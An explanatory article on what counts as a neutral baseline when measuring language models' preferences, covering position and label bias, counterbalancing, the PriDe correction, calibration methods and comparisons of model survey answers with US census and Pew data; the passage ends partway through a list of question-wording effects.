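# What counts as a neutral baseline when measuring a language model's preferences

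## What a baseline is and why preference tests need one

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers now ask these models many questions that have no correct answer, such as which of two tasks to do or which of two lives to save. When a model consistently favors some answers over others, they call this a preference. Claims about a model's political slant, safety and even possible welfare are based on such results.

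To say that a model prefers X to Y, a tester has to decide what the answers would look like if the model preferred neither. The baseline is this expected result, which the tester treats as "no preference" or "no effect" and compares with the observed answers. With two options, the right baseline is often not 50%, because many models tend to pick the option that comes first or the one labeled A, and some decline to answer.

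### From a question to a number

Most tests use a forced choice, a question with a fixed set of options, usually two, and no way to abstain. A typical prompt, from *Incoherent Values?* (2026), gives two descriptions labeled Option A and Option B, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and an instruction to reply with only one letter.

A single reply is weak evidence, because the output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually draws one token according to those probabilities. A tester can therefore ask the same question many times and count the replies. The alternative is to read the probabilities directly. If the model computes a score a for the letter A and a score b for the letter B, the share of A is

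p(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same formula for ratings from 0 to 5, and reports that it nearly eliminated unreadable answers and made repeated questioning unnecessary. But developers of closed models often withhold the probabilities the formula needs. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that repeated sampling can approximate them. When a model reasons before it answers, the first token is not yet the answer, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) points out. The formula also discards everything except the two letters, so if a model gives 2% to A, 1% to B and the other 97% to words that open a refusal, the formula returns 67% for A.

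For one pair of options, the summary number is the share of answers that chose X. For many options, testers fit a rating to each one, using either the Elo system from chess or the closely related Bradley–Terry model. Under Bradley–Terry, if X has rating x and Y has rating y, the predicted chance that the language model picks X over Y is 1 / (1 + exp(y − x)).

Researchers disagree about what counts as a choice. A stated preference is one that a model reports when asked, while a revealed preference is one that its choices show. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, elicited stated preferences by comparing values in the abstract, and revealed ones through detailed moral dilemmas. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, don't count hypothetical dilemmas as choices, so they had each of their 20 models pick one of two tasks and then start work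 on it. Mahajan and colleagues also warn that a forced choice doesn't distinguish between a strong preference, a weak one, uncertainty, and indifference (having no preference between the two options), because the model answers with a letter in every case.

The kind of model being tested also matters. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text. They then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, which makes it a chat model. The public mostly uses chat models, and most preference tests concern them. A base model has no chat format, so a tester has to write the question as a passage for it to complete.

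### The questionnaire's share in the answer

Pollsters faced the same difficulty with people. Huang (2026) writes in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that survey science spent decades learning that a recorded answer is "a joint product of ...". The psychologist Norbert Schwarz explains in *Measurement* that people can seldom recall a finished opinion, so they form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

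The effects can be large. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When they answered in their own words, 35% named the economy, but when it appeared on a list of five issues, 58% chose it. Which figure counts as the true one depends on what the question was for.

The order of the response options can also affect results. Schwarz recounts a telephone survey on whether divorce should be easier to obtain, more difficult, or stay as it is. Interviewers read out "more difficult" either second or last. Putting it last raised its share by a nonsignificant 5 points among people aged 54 and younger, and by 36.4 points among those aged 70 and older. The older group seemed far more conservative about divorce than the younger group when "more difficult" came last, but age made no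 reliable difference when it came second. Schwarz concludes that a gap between age groups may reflect a true difference, a difference in how people respond to the question, or an unknown mixture of both. A gap between two language models could have the same explanations.

Pollsters therefore randomise the order of the options. According to Pew Research Center, this spreads the bias evenly over the options but does not eliminate it. The remedy carries over to language models better than the psychology behind it does. People tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it, but *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values, cautions that this account does not transfer directly to models.

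### Three uses of a baseline

The most familiar use of a baseline is as a null hypothesis. The tester assumes the model has no preference, calculates how often chance alone would produce answers as lopsided as the observed ones, and rejects the assumption if that would very rarely happen. The hard part is knowing what chance alone would produce. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five question formats, and measured what share of the differences between the models' preferences changed with the format. Hung also simulated 200 studies of the same size in which the format had no effect. Noise alone produced an average share of 28%, and a share above 36.5% in one simulation out of twenty, so zero would have been too low a baseline. The observed share was 87.6%, well above what noise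 produced, but it is based on only five of the eight models because the other three gave too few usable answers.

A null hypothesis also depends on how many independent pieces of evidence the tester has. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models each of 225 questions 30 times, at a setting that makes a model give almost the same reply each time. They calculate that treating the 6,750 replies per model as independent would have understated the uncertainty by a factor of about 5.5.

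A baseline can also serve as the zero point of a scale. Bradley–Terry ratings have no natural zero, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 10 to every rating changes none of the predicted choices. The ratings can therefore rank tasks, but they can't show which tasks a model favours and which it avoids. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it included opt-out tasks such as "Do nothing" and treated their average rating as neutral. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% rated below that baseline, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact.

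This zero is appealing because a negative score means that the model would generally choose doing nothing over the task. But "Do nothing" is itself an option that a model can favour or avoid. If training for helpfulness makes a model reluctant to pick it, the zero falls and almost everything else scores as positive. A small follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *do llms have stable preferences*, found that the zero can shift with the format. For Claude Haiku 4.5, opting out rated below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes another attempt, by Ren and colleagues, to find an absolute zero on a model's utility scale, so that values above it count as positive and values below it as negative.

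A model can score at a scale's zero point and still have firm views. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. A model's score is the number of times it sides with the first group, divided by the number of times it sides with either. A model that sides with each group equally often scores 0.5, the zero point on this scale, even if it has a firm view on every question.

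The remaining use of a baseline is to isolate a cause. This requires a second condition that differs from the first in only one respect, which is hard to arrange. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) consider a tester who changes a patient's gender in a medical question and sees the diagnosis change. The edit also changed the wording, and models react to wording. So they compare the edit's effect with that of a harmless rewording of about the same size, which they liken to a placebo. Measuring the effect of chat training raises a similar problem, because the base model needs a differently phrased prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) addresses this by also giving the chat model the base model's phrasing, so that the two models can be compared on the same wording.

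### The candidates

Five baselines recur in the literature on model preferences, and each brings an assumption with it.

- Chance level is the share that each option would get if answers were picked uniformly at random, 1/k for k options; the assumption is that a model without a preference behaves like a fair coin or die.
- Counterbalanced answers come from asking the same question with the options in every order, or under every label, and averaging; the assumption is that whatever a position or letter adds to X in one version, it takes away in another.
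- The refusal rate is the share of answers that decline the question although no option to decline was offered; a tester who reads it as "no preference" assumes that the model is declining to rank the options, and is not merely reacting to the topic or the format.
- The base model's answers stand for the state before chat training; the assumption is that the base model can take the test at all.
- A matched control prompt is changed about as much as the test prompt, but in a way that should not affect the answer; the assumption is that the two changes disturb the model equally, apart from the one feature under study.

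The assumption behind using a base model as a baseline can fail because the model may not answer in the required format. Liu and colleagues started with base models and had to run a first round of training, partly to teach them to put an option number where the answer belongs.

An order effect is any change in the answer when the same options appear in a different order. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears, regardless of its content, and label bias is the same tendency toward a particular letter or symbol. The extreme case is position-lock, in which the model gives the same letter even after the options behind the letters have changed places. Under counterbalancing, position-lock averages out to exactly 50%, the same result as true indifference.

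When option order isn't counterbalanced, the effect of position bias on a model's score depends on how the test arranges its options. In GYROval, the score is the share of a model's answers that fall on one chosen side of each question. Didenko and colleagues could identify that side from the wording in 141 questions, and it was the second option in 129 of them. They kept the order fixed in the main run after a pilot found no substantial order effect. On those 141 questions, a model that always picked the second option would score 91.5%, whatever the questions asked.

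### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A tester asks a chat model to choose between X and Y, 100 times with X printed first and 100 times with Y first.

| | Picks X | Picks Y | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X printed first | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| X printed second | 40 | 50 | 10 |

A tester who ran only the first order and dropped the refusals would report that the model picks X in 90 of 95 answers, or 94.7%, which looks like a nearly unanimous preference compared with a chance level of 50%. Running only the second order would give X in 40 of 90 answers, or 44.4%, which looks like a mild preference for Y. The average of the two shares is 69.6% for X.

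If every draw counts, the result is 65% for X, 27.5% for Y and 7.5% refusals. X still leads, but the tester now has to interpret the refusals, which could be a third kind of answer, a sign of indifference or missing data.

The same table also yields a first-position rate, the share of answers that went to whichever option came first. It is 94.7% when X comes first and 55.6% when X comes second, or 75.1% on average, so the model's habit of picking the first option is stronger than its tilt toward X. This habit can also serve as a baseline. A model with the habit but no preference would pick X 75.1% of the time when X comes first and 24.9% of the time when it comes second. The observed shares for X are 19.6 points higher in both orders, and X's average share of 69.6% is also 19.6 points above 50%, because correcting each order for the habit is the same calculation as averaging over both orders.

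That calculation assumes that being listed first adds the same number of percentage points in either order. This is doubtful near the top of the scale, where a share of 94.7% has little room to rise. Wang and colleagues, who found large position biases in several of their models, include position bias in the Bradley–Terry formula as a factor that multiplies the odds instead of adding points. A simplified version of their method, applied to the table, starts with odds for X of 18 to 1 in the first order and 0.8 to 1 in the second. The geometric mean of these odds is about 3.8 to 1, or 79.1% for X. Both methods remove position bias, but their estimates differ by almost ten points.

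If the draws are independent, the 69.6% figure has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 2.9 points, which puts it nearly seven standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. That is enough to reject 50% as a null hypothesis for this wording of the question. Repeating the same wording, however many times, gives no evidence about other wordings.

Suppose a base model never refuses and picks X 68% of the time, averaged over both orders. The chat model's 69.6% is only 1.6 points higher, well within sampling error. The chat model still favours X, but its training as an assistant does not appear to be the reason. The averages could hide a change, though. If the base model picks X 68% of the time in each order, chat training left the preference for X almost unchanged but added a strong pull toward the first position. And if the tester counts every draw, including refusals, the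 chat model's share of X is 65%, three points below the base model's, so the small effect of training changes sign.

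## Exam questions: correcting for a model's preferred letters

When a model answers A to 60% of the questions in a survey of values, it may favour the letter itself or the content of the options labelled A. A tester can tell these apart on an exam, because the answer key shows how often A was right. Much of what researchers know about label bias and position bias therefore comes from multiple-choice exams. Value tests use the same format and are subject to the same biases, but they have no answer key that testers can use to detect them.

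### Moving the right answer

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three sets of exam questions. One set, MMLU, covers 57 subjects and gives four options per question. In one experiment they moved every right answer to the same letter. The table gives the percentage of questions that three of the models then got right.

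| Model | Original exam | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

An unbiased model would score about the same in every column. Llama-30B scored 27 points higher with the right answers at A than at D, while Falcon-40B scored 31 points lower at A than at D. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, led Llama-30B by 14 points on the original exam but fell 3 points behind it when every right answer was A.

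Zheng and colleagues measure the bias as the standard deviation of a model's recall across letters. A model's recall for A is the share it gets right of the questions whose answer is A. Counting how often the model picks each letter would mislead whenever the answer key contains more Cs than As. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points for GPT-3.5-turbo, 8.5 for Llama-30B and more than 20 for some of the weakest models. A value test has no answer key, so it can't use this measure.

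### Letters or positions

On an ordinary exam the option labeled A is also the first one, so a preference for A could be label bias or position bias. Zheng and colleagues separated the two for GPT-3.5-turbo with two further experiments. When they shuffled the letters, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom, the spread in recall only fell from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, the spread fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias is the main cause of the spread.

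The evidence is less clear for other models. Removing the letters lowered Llama-30B's spread only from 8.5 to 7.0, and it raised that of Llama-2-13B from 7.5 to 9.6. For open models such as these, removing the letters also changed the scoring method, from comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D to comparing the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length. That change could explain part of the difference.

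Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, also in 2023, attributed the problem to position. Didenko and colleagues cite the pair's finding that reordering the options lowered models' performance by between 13% and 75%. Zheng and colleagues object that the study never separated letters from positions and covered only GPT-4 and InstructGPT on a handful of tasks. The objection is fair, but their own results also show that position has a real effect in several models, which they describe as irregular. Testers who swap the contents behind fixed letters don't need to settle the dispute, because the swap balances both biases. The distinction matters more to testers who hope to solve the problem by dropping the letters.

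Other easy fixes did little for GPT-3.5-turbo. Numbering the options lowered the spread to 3.8 points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 4.5. Telling the model that the options were in random order raised it to 6.1. A tester also couldn't guess the favoured letter in advance. Models of different sizes in the Llama family had the same training data but favoured different letters, so the frequency of each letter in that data can't fully explain the preference.

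These are old models, and newer ones may do better. *The Order Effect*, from early 2025, says that models have improved but that it is unclear whether they have improved enough for ordinary use.

### How PriDe estimates and removes the bias

The straightforward remedy is counterbalancing. With four options, rotating them so that each appears once under every letter quadruples the cost, and using all 24 possible orders would multiply it by 24. Zheng and colleagues propose a cheaper method called PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation. It assumes that each observed probability is a product of two factors:

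P(letter) = prior(letter) × preference(content under that letter) / Z

The prior is the model's tendency to choose a letter regardless of what the option says, and the preference is its tendency to choose an option's content regardless of which letter labels it. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method has four steps.

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each with the options in every rotation.
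2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Every content has appeared under every letter exactly once, so the contents add the same amount to each letter's average, and any difference between the averages comes from the letters.
3. Convert these averages back into probabilities that add up to 1. This gives the prior for one question, and the mean over the sample gives the prior for the whole test.
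4. Ask each remaining question only once, divide the probability of each letter by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

None of these steps uses the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, full rotation reduced the spread in recall by an average of 8.6 points and took four times the usual computation. PriDe with a 5% sample reduced it by 5.6 points with 1.15 times the usual computation. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, where a preference for a letter can change the result. This is a concern for anyone testing preferences, because a choice between two defensible options is likely to be close.

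The factorisation assumes that the prior doesn't depend on how the options are arranged, and that the model's preference for an option's content doesn't depend on its place in the list. An option such as "none of the above" breaks the second assumption, because its meaning changes when it moves to the top.

### The same answers, three different preferences

In the invented example from the previous section, a model picked X in 94.7% of its non-refusing answers when X came first and in 44.4% when X came second. Averaging the two percentages gave 69.6% for X, while averaging on the scale of odds gave 79.1%. PriDe also gives 79.1%. If the first option is always labeled A, the odds of A over B are 18 to 1 in the first order and 1.25 to 1 in the second. Averaging their logarithms gives a prior of about 4.74 to 1, or 82.6% for A. In the first order, X is labeled A, so dividing 18 by 4.74 gives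 corrected odds of 3.8 to 1 for X. In the second order, X is labeled B, so its odds of 0.8 to 1 are multiplied by 4.74, which also gives 3.8 to 1, or 79.1%.

Another plausible account of the same data is that the model sometimes picks A regardless of the content and otherwise follows its preference. On this account, the gap between the two orders is the share of automatic A answers, 50.3%. The remaining 49.7% of answers reflect the content, and X gets 44.4 of those 49.7 points, or 89.4%.

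| Assumption about the letter | Estimated preference for X |
|---|---|
| None; average the two shares | 69.6% |
| It multiplies the odds by a fixed factor (PriDe) | 79.1% |
| It decides a fixed share of answers by itself | 89.4% |

The 69.6% has the advantage of needing no theory, since it is the share X would get if a coin toss decided the order of the options. But it is biased toward 50% as a measure of how much the model favours X, because the averaging credits half of any automatic answers to X and half to Y. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in their exams, where rotation made the averaged probabilities noticeably flatter.

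With two options and two orders, the three methods always agree on which side of 50% X falls, so a tester can use any of them to find which option the model favours. The choice matters when the tester wants to say how strong the preference is, or to compare its strength with another. The answers to one pair can't show which method is right, because the last two each use two unknowns to fit two shares, so both fit perfectly. With four options in four rotations, PriDe uses six unknowns to fit twelve independent numbers, so a bad fit would show. For two-option tests, the tester has to check whether a single prior fits many pairs.

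Odds calculated from counted replies are also sensitive to zero counts. If Y had received no answers in the first order, the odds would have been infinite and the estimate for X would have been 100%, even with a share of 44.4% in the second order.

### Questions without content

Another way to find a model's prior is to ask it a question with no content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive, followed by a new review to classify. When they replaced the new review with "N/A", the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They treated the excess over 50% as bias and corrected for it by dividing each label's probability by its probability under "N/A". A review that scores 60% positive then counts as negative, since 0.60/0.618 is smaller than 0.40/0.382. Across a range of tasks,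 the correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Deciding which input counts as empty is difficult. On one set of film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 74.2% with "N/A" as the empty input, 69.1% with "the" and 79.4% with "the man." On a set of news articles, "the man." did worse than "N/A". Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs because that gave the best results on the news articles. A value test has no right answers, so accuracy can't guide the choice, and each empty input would define a slightly different neutral point.

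An empty input can also carry meaning. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model leans toward "yes". The correction then treats this reasonable judgement as a bias and shifts all the model's other answers toward "no".

Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured models' preferences among exam letters with an empty question in which every option was the word "choice", averaging over all 24 orders of the letters. All five of their small models strongly preferred A, a letter that models also favour in surveys. On the real exam, GPT-2 was right nearly every time when the answer was A and almost never otherwise. The two Llama models had also preferred A on the empty question, but their accuracy on the real exam did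 not depend significantly on which letter was right. A preference that decides the answer when the options are identical may have little effect when they differ, and in that case subtracting it in full would create a bias against A.

### When the wording is the bias

Comparing the probabilities of the options' words instead of their letters introduces a different bias. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but the model spreads its probability over every possible phrase, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which isn't an option. The right option can therefore lose to a wrong one that is a more common phrase.

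One correction divides the probability of an answer after the full question by its probability after a short prompt that indicates only what kind of answer should follow. The resulting score measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. In one test item, the model has to complete "The bar closed because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", but "it was 3 AM" scored higher after each probability was divided by the phrase's probability after the word "because" alone. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method gave the best or joint best result on 62.5% of 16 question sets, against 18.75% for the next best method.

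To check that competition between phrases was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed some of the questions, so that the model had to predict the same sentence, such as "the bar closed", after each candidate reason. This removed the competition because there was only one phrase to score. The uncorrected method did about as well on these questions as the corrected one had on the originals.

On the easy version of ARC, the correction lowered the largest model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many right answers there were stock phrases, such as a textbook line about how clouds form. Their high likelihood in advance was evidence that they were right, and dividing by it removed that evidence. The same could happen in a value test. A model may give "tell the truth" a high probability in almost any context. The correction removes the effect of that high probability, whether it only reflects how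 common the words are or is part of what a tester means by saying that the model values honesty.

### How far the corrections work and transfer

A correction can raise accuracy but leave much of the bias in place, so *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) measured the bias itself in ten models on 279 tasks. One measure compares a model's accuracy on questions with different right answers, and the other compares its average probabilities with an even split. The two can give different results. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 55% on every question looks nearly balanced on the second measure, but its answer is always "yes" if the tester takes the likelier option.

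The two measures disagreed in practice. Instruction tuning made accuracy more even across answers, but it often moved the average probabilities further from an even split. Testers who read probabilities could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from testers who count each model's top answers about whether instruction tuning made a model more neutral.

In these tests, the "N/A" correction improved accuracy little or not at all, and it made the bias of instruction-tuned models substantially worse. A variant that builds its empty inputs from random words in the test questions did better, but it mostly failed on instruction-tuned models when the prompt had eight or more worked examples. The best calibration method was one of Reif and Schwartz's own, which estimates the bias from the model's predictions on those worked examples. Most preference tests study chat models, which are instruction-tuned,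 so the original "N/A" method is a poor candidate for their baseline.

Results are similar for more recent models. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Their correction averages the log-probability of each answer over about 100 questions, with each answer correct equally often, and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on later questions. This raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of yes–no reading questions from 59.0% to 87.9%. The model had less initial bias on four-option exam questions, and the correction changed its accuracy on them by less than one percentage point. The "N/A" method lowered its accuracy on those questions by 9.5 to 14 percentage points.

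They then applied a correction estimated in one setting to another that differed only in the model, the set of questions or the prompt format. A transfer counted as successful if it achieved at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction of a correction estimated in the new setting. Of the transfers between sets of questions, 21.93% succeeded, as did 10.42% of transfers between models and between prompt formats. On average, a correction from another model or another prompt format left the bias slightly worse than no correction did.

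Zheng and colleagues had been more optimistic, finding that PriDe's priors carried over reasonably well between four subject areas of MMLU and ARC-Challenge, with a slight loss of accuracy when the gap was large. The two results are compatible. Zheng and colleagues kept the model and the four-letter format fixed and tested whether a prior estimated on one set of questions still reduced the bias on another, while Bhatt and Ivanova covered more kinds of questions and set a stricter standard. Together, the results suggest that a prior can carry over between similar questions in the same format, but that testers shouldn't count on it beyond that.

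### Ten options and no right answer

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) uses the exam format to test values. It gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten possible answers. Each answer reflects the values of a different group of societies, such as Nordic Europe or Confucian Asia, without naming the group, so chance level is 10%. The options are ordered by a Latin square, which puts each group's answer in each of the ten positions equally often.

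All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, with an average share of 20.2%. Eastern Europe came last at 5.6%. The models still favoured the first position even though the positions were balanced. If position had no effect, each group's answer would get 10% of its choices in each position. Confucian Asia's answer got 15.6% of its choices in the first position, and Eastern Europe's got 15.5%. The Nordic answer was the only exception, with 11.4% in the first position and 12.7% in the fourth.

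Rahman and Salam call the position effects negligible, based on a standard measure of association. They are right about the overall ranking, but the effect on an unpopular answer is not small. Their counts imply that the models chose the Eastern European answer about 8.7% of the time when it came first and 3.6% when it came eighth, and that they chose the Nordic answer about 23% of the time when it came first. Position can therefore more than double an unpopular answer's share, but it falls far short of explaining the gap between the most and least popular groups.

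The balance also holds only across the whole test. Each model saw each dilemma in a single order, so the results can't show what a model prefers in any one dilemma. Changing the order also can't correct for wording. OpenAI's o3 model wrote all ten answers to every dilemma, and if it wrote more appealing advice for some groups than for others, a share above 10% would partly reflect the wording.

### Borrowing a prior from an exam

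A model's letter prior, measured once on an exam, is probably not a reliable neutral point for questions about values. The prior is supposed to concern only the letters, and Zheng and colleagues got stable estimates from as little as 2% of an exam. But going from an exam to a value test changes the questions and usually the prompt, and Bhatt and Ivanova found that changing either one alone was usually enough to spoil the correction. Their own method can't be used unchanged on a value test either, because it relies on the answer key to balance the questions. If the honest option in a value test were always "Yes", subtracting the average pull toward "Yes" would also subtract the model's preference for honesty.

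Rotation puts every option under every letter, which achieves the balance without an answer key. PriDe can therefore estimate its prior over the letters from the value questions themselves. However, it needs the letters' probabilities, and Didenko and colleagues conclude that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return only text. That is slightly too strong, since Zheng and colleagues approximated GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities by drawing 100 answers per question, but reordering is usually simpler than drawing that many answers.

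On an exam, a good correction usually raises accuracy too, which gives the tester an independent check. A value test lacks that check, so the tester has to see whether the corrected preference stays the same when the options swap positions. Suppose an exam had given the invented model a prior of 70% for A, while its answers about X and Y imply 82.6%. After correction with the exam's prior, X would get 88.5% when it came first and 65.1% when it came second. The mismatch shows that the exam's prior is too weak for this question, but the tester can see it only by asking in both orders, and those answers are enough to estimate the prior without the exam.

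## The US census questionnaire: random answers as the baseline

Although a survey has no answer key, a tester can check whether a model's answers are closer to a human population's recorded answers or to the even spread that random picking would produce. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) made this comparison using the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau conducts every year. The models' answers were closer to the even spread. This result cast doubt on an earlier claim about whose opinions language models reflect.

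### Twenty-five questions and three measures

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 survey, on topics such as sex, marital status, health insurance, employment and income. The 43 models ranged from 110 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They included base models from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and chat models such as GPT-4. Each prompt gave a question, its options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the word "Answer:". The researchers took the models' answers from the probabilities of the letters and compared them with the anonymised answers of about 3.2 million people.

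They measured the spread of the answers by normalised entropy. If a question has k options with shares p₁ to pₖ, this is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

It equals 0 when one option gets everything and 1 when all options get equal shares. A 90–10 split between two options gives 0.47.

The distance between a model's shares r and a population's shares c is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

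KL(r‖c) = r₁ log(r₁/c₁) + … + rₖ log(rₖ/cₖ)

It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. With logarithms to base 2, a model that splits 50–50 is 0.74 away from a population that splits 90–10.

A-bias measures the pull of the letter A. The tester asks a question with its options in every order, leaves the letters in alphabetical order, and averages the probability of A:

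A-bias = average P("A") − 1/k

A model that chooses only by content has an A-bias of 0, whatever it prefers. With four options, A-bias ranges from −0.25 for a model that never answers A to 0.75 for one that always does. Unlike the spread in recall that Zheng and colleagues used on exams, A-bias can be measured without an answer key. But A is always the first option here, so A-bias combines label bias and position bias.

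### What averaging over the orders left

When the options were in the survey's original order, the spread (entropy) of a model's answers depended little on the question. Americans divide almost evenly on sex, while most answer "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months, but the models' answers to the two questions had similar entropy. Entropy differed mainly between models, rising steadily with model size.

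Every model was substantially biased toward answer A. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to put nearly all their probability on one letter, and chat models were about as biased as base models. GPT-2 would seem to represent a population with too many of whichever sex was listed first.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also shuffled letters and positions independently for some of the open models. Label bias was more common than position bias, and position bias shrank faster as models grew. They then replaced A, B, C with letters of similar frequency in English, such as R, S and N. This reduced label bias somewhat but made position bias much stronger, so choosing better labels may not fix the problem.

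To adjust for both biases, they averaged each option's probability over all possible orders. They used at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at most 50 for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI charges for each query. After this adjustment, the base models' answers had a normalised entropy of about 1 for every question and model size. The earlier differences between large and small base models had come mostly from their biases.

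But a position-locked model, which picks the same letter whatever answer it labels, also averages out to an even split across the different answer orders. An adjusted entropy of 1 therefore doesn't mean that a model spread its answers evenly in any single order. The small base models seem to have mostly chosen by letter, while the larger ones often gave nearly even answers before any averaging.

### Closer to random than to the census

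Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then calculated the KL divergence from each model's answers to those of the US population, to those of each of the 50 states and to a uniform distribution, averaged over the 25 questions. Every model was closest to uniform. For base models this follows from the entropy result. The chat models' answers varied more from question to question, but this didn't consistently bring them closer to the census. Chat training clearly reduced their distance from the census only in models larger than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 resembled the population most, but it was closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

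That count depends partly on the choice of KL divergence, which penalises a model heavily for giving probability to answers that few people give. Suppose a population splits 98–2 and a model splits 80–20. The model is 18 percentage points from the population and 30 from an even split. But its KL divergence is 0.43 from the population and 0.28 from the even split, so it would count as closer to random. Some of GPT-4's other 19 questions may be like this.

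For open models, the finding doesn't depend on that choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 1,500 US opinion questions and about 2,300 international ones, using the similarity measures of earlier studies. Every model's answers were again closer to uniform than to those of any human group. They left OpenAI's models out of this part because of the cost.

### Why divided groups seem well represented

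The US opinion questions came from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. Its similarity score is 1 minus the distance between the model's answers and the group's. The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's answers into the group's. For a yes–no question, the score is 1 minus the difference in the share answering yes.

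The base models were most similar to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that these models had all learned from snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar pools of writers. They also found groups that every model matched poorly, such as widowed people and those aged 65 and older.

Simple arithmetic can produce the same pattern. In this invented example, two groups and two models answer three questions, and the table shows the share of "yes" answers.

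| | Group P | Group Q | Even model | Leaning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 40% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Question 2 | 55% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Question 3 | 45% | 85% | 50% | 60% |

The even model differs from group P by 10, 5 and 5 points, for a similarity of 0.93, and from group Q by 40, 30 and 35 points, for a similarity of 0.65. It seems to represent group P only because P is more evenly divided. If everyone in both groups switched to the opposite answer, both scores would stay the same, so they can't depend on what either group believes.

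The problem remains when a model has a mild preference. On all three questions, the leaning model's preferred answer matches the majority of group Q and differs from the majority of group P, yet the model scores 0.83 for group P and 0.75 for group Q.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew data. Low earners, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers among the income, ideology and religion groups. People aged 65 and older and the widowed gave the least even answers among the age and marital-status groups. The differences in score between groups were small. OpenAI's base model davinci, for example, scored 0.801 for people earning less than $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more. For base models, the entropy explanation is convincing and makes the explanation about pools of writers unnecessary.

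It is weaker for some tuned models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, far from an even spread. The model scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for very conservative people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say order and label biases could cause such a liberal shift. But Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they reordered the options, and the replication on Pew questions didn't include OpenAI's models. Three large open chat models also departed from the entropy pattern before adjustment.

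### Wording effects in people and models

If models answer surveys as people do, they should also be swayed by the same features of a question. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew surveys, each pair consisting of an original and an altered version. Five kinds of alteration are known to shift people's answers:

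- a leading phrase such as "Wouldn't you agree"
- asking whether to forbid something instead of whether to allow it
- reversing the options
- adding "don't know"
- adding or removing a middle option

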